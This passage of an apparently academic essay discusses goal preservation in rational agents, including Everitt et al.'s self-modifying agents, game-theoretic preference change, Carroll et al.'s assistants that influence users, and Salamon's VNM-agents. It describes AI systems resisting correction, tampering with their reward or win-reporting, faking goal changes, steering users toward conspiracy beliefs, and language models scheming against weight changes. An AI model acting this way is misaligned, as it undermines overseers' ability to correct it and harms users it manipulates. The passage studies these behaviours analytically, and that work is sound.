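| By its present goal, counting only today | 10 | 10 |

An agent that judges both days by its present goal will keep that goal. An agent that judges each day by the goal it has on that day will switch, and one that counts only today will be indifferent. All three can calculate correctly and agree about what will happen.

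Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved general results about three kinds of agent, which they call realistic, hedonistic and ignorant. For two days, and without discounting, each adds up the following scores:

- Realistic: its present goal's score for today, plus its present goal's score for what it will really do tomorrow.
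- Hedonistic: its new goal's score for today, plus its new goal's score for tomorrow.
- Ignorant: its present goal's score for today, plus its present goal's score for what it would do tomorrow if it hadn't changed.

All three agents score keeping the goal at 20. The realistic agent scores switching at 10, so it keeps its goal. The hedonistic agent scores switching at 30, counting nothing for today's paperclips because they have no value to an agent that wants cakes, so it switches. The ignorant agent scores switching at 20 and is indifferent. Unlike an agent that counts only today, it takes tomorrow into account, but it expects to keep making paperclips however it changes itself. It may therefore switch by accident, and it would then make only 10 paperclips.

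Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it type in a new utility function. Its possible utility functions all run from 0 to 1, so a hedonistic agent would type in one that gives every situation a 1. If each step counts for 0.9 as much as the step before, scoring 1 forever adds up to 10, the highest possible total. The agent then has no reason to play well. At worst, it will care only about surviving to keep receiving that score.

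A realistic agent would leave the bug alone, because it can see that its future self would lose at chess. The proof starts with an agent that is choosing well by its original goal and is considering a change that would make it act worse by that goal in some situation that might arise. Making the change would give it a lower expected score than staying as it is, so it won't make the change. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

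Bill Hibbard proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but assumed that an agent changes itself only when it expects a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues show that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes even if it breaks ties at random. It might, for example, rewrite its code to run faster but still choose equally good moves.

The theorem that realistic agents do well by their original goals is nearly a tautology, but it is useful because it identifies the two assumptions behind the argument for goal preservation. The agent must foresee the effects of changing itself and judge them by its present goal. An agent could lack either feature and still be very capable in other ways. The theorem also does not rule out every kind of cheating, since a realistic chess player might tamper with the program that reports who has won.

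Designers may not want a realistic agent. If they give it the wrong goal, it will resist correction. If it is supposed to learn what people value by revising its utility function, it will have a reason to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, because unfamiliar actions usually have lower expected utility by its current estimates.

People don't always judge the future as realistic agents do. Aneri judges like a realistic agent if she chooses a job by her present values, and roughly as in the second row of the table if she goes by the values she would have in each job. Pettigrew would allow her something in between. Few people would call her incompetent at choosing means to ends if she joined the police.

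### Marian's wall

Some philosophers deny that being rational about means obliges an agent to keep its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on means-rationality because they want their argument to apply to agents with almost any goal. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it still has.

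Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows this goal will disappear overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all that day, doesn't press the button, and spends the next day in the garden. She doesn't seem to have neglected her goal on either day, because she worked towards it on the first day and no longer had it on the second.

Southan, Ward and Semler claim only that an agent that abandons a goal isn't making a mistake about means. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals.

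Critics reply that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one unless she presses. Someone who wants to be at a wedding overseas on Friday, but lets Monday's only ship leave without him, has made his mistake by Monday evening. Marian's mistake likewise comes before anything has gone wrong with the wall.

Southan, Ward and Semler answer that a goal is a special kind of means. If Marian threw away her paint, she would wake up wanting a blue wall she could not have, but if she lets her goal disappear, she will wake up without any unmet goal. They accept that it is normally irrational to make sure you will lack the means to your ends, but make an exception when you will lack the end itself.

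The two sides therefore disagree about whether a goal someone has today counts against a future in which she has dropped it. The critics think it does, because Marian wants the wall to be blue, and its colour doesn't depend on what she wants tomorrow. Southan, Ward and Semler think that once she stops caring, leaving the wall unpainted isn't a failure on her part. Everitt and colleagues' definition of a realistic agent assumes the critics' answer, because the agent uses its present utility function to evaluate every future day, whatever goal it has by then.

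Both answers are right about some goals. A man who plans to have curry tonight won't mind missing it if he fancies pasta by then. Parfit described desires like this as conditional on their own persistence. But a father who wants his daughter to be safe next year wants this whether or not he still loves her then. If someone offered him a pill that would make him stop caring and leave her in danger, he would have a strong reason to refuse. Marian should press the button if her goal is like the father's, but she doesn't need to if it is like the plan to have curry.

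Southan, Ward and Semler have therefore found a gap in the claim that all rational agents have an instrumental reason to protect their goals. An agent whose only goals were like the wish for curry could let them fade and lose nothing it still wanted. Bostrom could accept this, because he claims only that many agents with a wide range of goals will protect them. He also notes that people often seem content to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are.

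The requirement that some philosophers defended against Korsgaard, to take the necessary means or give up the end, also applies to Marian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, she could comply by intending to press the button, by giving up the end, or by ceasing to believe that pressing is necessary. The requirement would let her give up on the wall at once, but not go on wanting a blue wall until bedtime while refusing to press, which is what she does in the example. The encyclopedia adds that the ways of complying don't seem equally rational, since people shouldn't change their beliefs about buttons just to make their plans coherent.

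Even if Marian should press, that doesn't settle how many agents would. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, used decision theory to study agents whose desires are picked at random, and found that they lean towards preserving them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom first needs to explain what "promoting" a goal means. For example, if Marian's neighbour will finish the wall anyway, keeping her goal does nothing to make the wall blue.

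### When present goals recommend a change

A realistic agent will change its goal if the change itself brings about more of what it now wants. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the goals an agent gives itself affect the world only through its actions. This assumption is reasonable for a chessboard, but it fails when other people can tell what an agent wants.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by being seen as committed, or even as irrational. Parfit later imagined an armed robber who threatens a man's children to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer move him. The robber can see this, so he has nothing to gain by carrying out his threats. Because the man cares about his children, he has reason to become someone who, for a short time,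 doesn't respond to that concern.

Resentment can be profitable for the same reason. Suppose Ben can offer to split £10 equally with Ann or demand £8 for himself. If he demands £8, Ann can accept the remaining £2 or refuse, in which case neither gets anything. If she cares only about money, she will accept, so Ben demands £8. But suppose she minds being exploited as much as losing £3. Accepting is then worth −1 to her, so she would refuse. If Ben knows this, he offers an equal split and she gets £5. Someone in Ann's position who cared only about money would therefore gain by becoming resentful, provided Ben could see the change.

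In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced models in which evolution could favour such preferences. People in these models choose rationally by their own preferences, but the preferences that bring more material success spread. If Ben's neighbours are all like Ann and he can see who is resentful, the resentful ones get £5 each and the others £2, so resentment spreads.

Whether he can see which neighbours are resentful matters a great deal. If he can't, and a share v of them are resentful, demanding £8 earns him 8 × (1 − v) on average. That is more than £5 if fewer than three-eighths are resentful, so he will demand £8 from everyone. The resentful will then get nothing and do worse than neighbours who accept £2.

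Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel generalised the point in *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007), proving that in almost every game, a player gains from having preferences that differ somewhat from her actual payoffs, because of how opponents respond. Evolution therefore needn't produce people who maximise their actual payoffs, and this can remain true when others see their preferences only imperfectly. An agent that could deliberately rewrite its preferences and prove it had done so would have the same opportunities.

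Such an agent might prefer to fake the change. Ann could scowl at Ben and hope for an equal split, but if he demanded £8 anyway, she would accept the remaining £2. If Ben can inspect her preferences, only a real change will work. That is risky, because if Ben then demands £8 by mistake, the resentful Ann will refuse and get nothing. If he makes this mistake with probability m, she gets £5 × (1 − m) on average, which is more than a certain £2 as long as m is below 0.6.

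Bostrom allows for cases like Ann's. An agent that others don't trust might make keeping its promises a final goal and let them check that it has done so. Omohundro likewise accepts that an agent could deter attackers by coming to value revenge. Bostrom adds that others may simply have preferences about an agent's goals, as when a rich relative will leave money only to someone who sincerely shares his faith.

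His other exceptions don't depend on an audience. An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate, and Giang's wish to value frivolity is a human example. Storing a goal can also use more resources than the goal is worth. Suppose an agent uses the equivalent of 2 paperclips a year to store a part of its utility function that saves 500 paperclips once in a thousand years. That part saves half a paperclip a year on average, so the agent should delete it.

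In all these cases the agent judges the change by its present goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom say it should. But we can't infer that its goals will stay the same without knowing something about its circumstances. An agent much more powerful than everyone around it has little use for a reputation, but one that has to bargain with equals who can read its code might change its goals often.

### An assistant that can change its user

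An AI system that serves a person has to judge changes in that person's goals as well as changes in its own. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order her a burger.

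Designers usually represent what a user wants with a single, fixed reward function that scores the assistant's actions. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the user might be in, and let the assistant's actions affect the user's state of mind. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best by every reward function the user could come to have.

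Their main example is Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories. He would score each showing at −100 now, but at 100 once he had become a conspiracy theorist. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0 and that the assistant makes five choices in a row:

| How the assistant scores its options | Show them every time | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's state of mind at each step | 300 | 0 |
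| By Bob's original state of mind | −500 | 0 |

These are the first two scoring rules from the paperclip example, in reverse order and applied to Bob's goals instead of the assistant's. An assistant that scores each step by how Bob feels at the time will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because one bad experience leads to four good ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems implicitly work this way when developers train them to maximise clicks over a long period, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

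Going by Bob's original preferences protects him only if those preferences were good. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers measured them, the assistant will try to keep him that way. A therapy chatbot that serves a patient's initial preferences may encourage unhealthy thoughts that he would otherwise have come to question. The rule can also encourage influence. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. An assistant that went by his present ambition would push him into a life he would then dislike.

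A fixed utility function can reward an agent for changing someone else's preferences. Suppose we gave the assistant one permanent goal, to satisfy whatever Alice wants at the time. It could protect that goal forever and still order the burger when she changed her mind. But it would score each step by what she wanted at that step, so it would have the same reason to influence her as Bob's assistant had to influence him.

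Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring such cases and find fault with all of them. Some encourage influence that people wouldn't want, and others are so cautious that the assistant should do nothing in many situations. The scores alone can't settle the matter, because Bob's could equally describe a man who hates exercise until a coach gets him to take it up, and most people would think the coach had done him a favour. The designers have to decide which influences are legitimate before the assistant can calculate what to do. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose wants change.

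### Must a capable mind have a fixed utility function?

A designer may also doubt whether a fixed utility function is the right model of the assistant itself. Salamon's *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* uses "VNM-agent" (after von Neumann and Morgenstern) for an agent that has a fixed utility function and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Salamon observes that language models sometimes act like VNM-agents, for instance by scheming to prevent changes to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Perhaps any sufficiently clever mind would do this, or perhaps the models are imitating what people have written about AI.

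If an AI model worked out how training would change it and tried to protect its goals, that would be evidence about what its training had produced so far. It wouldn't show that rationality requires such behaviour.

Salamon compares the arguments for VNM-agents to physics problems about frictionless planes. The arguments may be correct about an idealised world, but other idealisations could lead to other kinds of mind. A person or an AI system that took one of these minds as a model might become more like it, just as people who learn expected utility theory sometimes start to calculate their own expected utility.

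Salamon gives an economy as a possible example of another kind of mind, one that can become better at getting things done without having a fixed utility function. Suppose a town rents its hall each evening to the highest bidder. Ann has £100 and wants a concert, and Ben has £80 and wants a boxing match, so the town gets a concert. When forecasters warn of a flood, Ann spends £40 on sandbags and Ben spends nothing. If the river doesn't rise, Ann has £60 left, so Ben outbids her and the town gets boxing.

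The town's choice between a concert and a boxing match on a dry evening changes when both options carry the same chance of a flood. This violates the independence condition, which says that adding the same chance of the same outcome to both options shouldn't reverse their ranking. An economist could restore consistency by treating a dry evening after a flood warning as a different option from an ordinary dry evening, but this kind of redescription can make almost any pattern of choices look consistent.

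The example counts against the idea that anything that grows more capable must act as if it had a single set of goals. It doesn't show that individual people lack a fixed utility function, since Ann and Ben may each have one. Salamon calls economies only a "maybe-example", because nobody has worked out mathematically how an economy could protect itself from invaders, thieves or people who take over its central bank. But Salamon knows of no such account for a VNM-agent either, and the parts of a VNM-agent might also start to pursue their own goals.

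One reply to Salamon is that an agent doesn't have to be a perfect VNM-agent to resist changes to its goals. If it cares about some future outcome, a plan to make it stop caring about that outcome will usually look bad to it. This seems right about Ann, who would oppose a law that gave her money to Ben. But nobody in the town is trying to preserve its overall preference for concerts, so the town has no similar reason to resist a change. An AI system made up of many agents with different goals could be more like the town, with each agent protecting its own goal while the system's behaviour drifted.

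Even an agent with a single goal might not want every other agent to share it. The discussion of Salamon's post gives the example of a mind that wants only to map one branch of mathematics. Results in other branches might help, and supervising researchers takes a lot of resources, so the mind might do best to create researchers who love mathematics in general and let them work unsupervised. Its own goal would stay the same, but it would have created many minds that don't share it. If they became more powerful than their creator, their goals would mainly determine what happened next.
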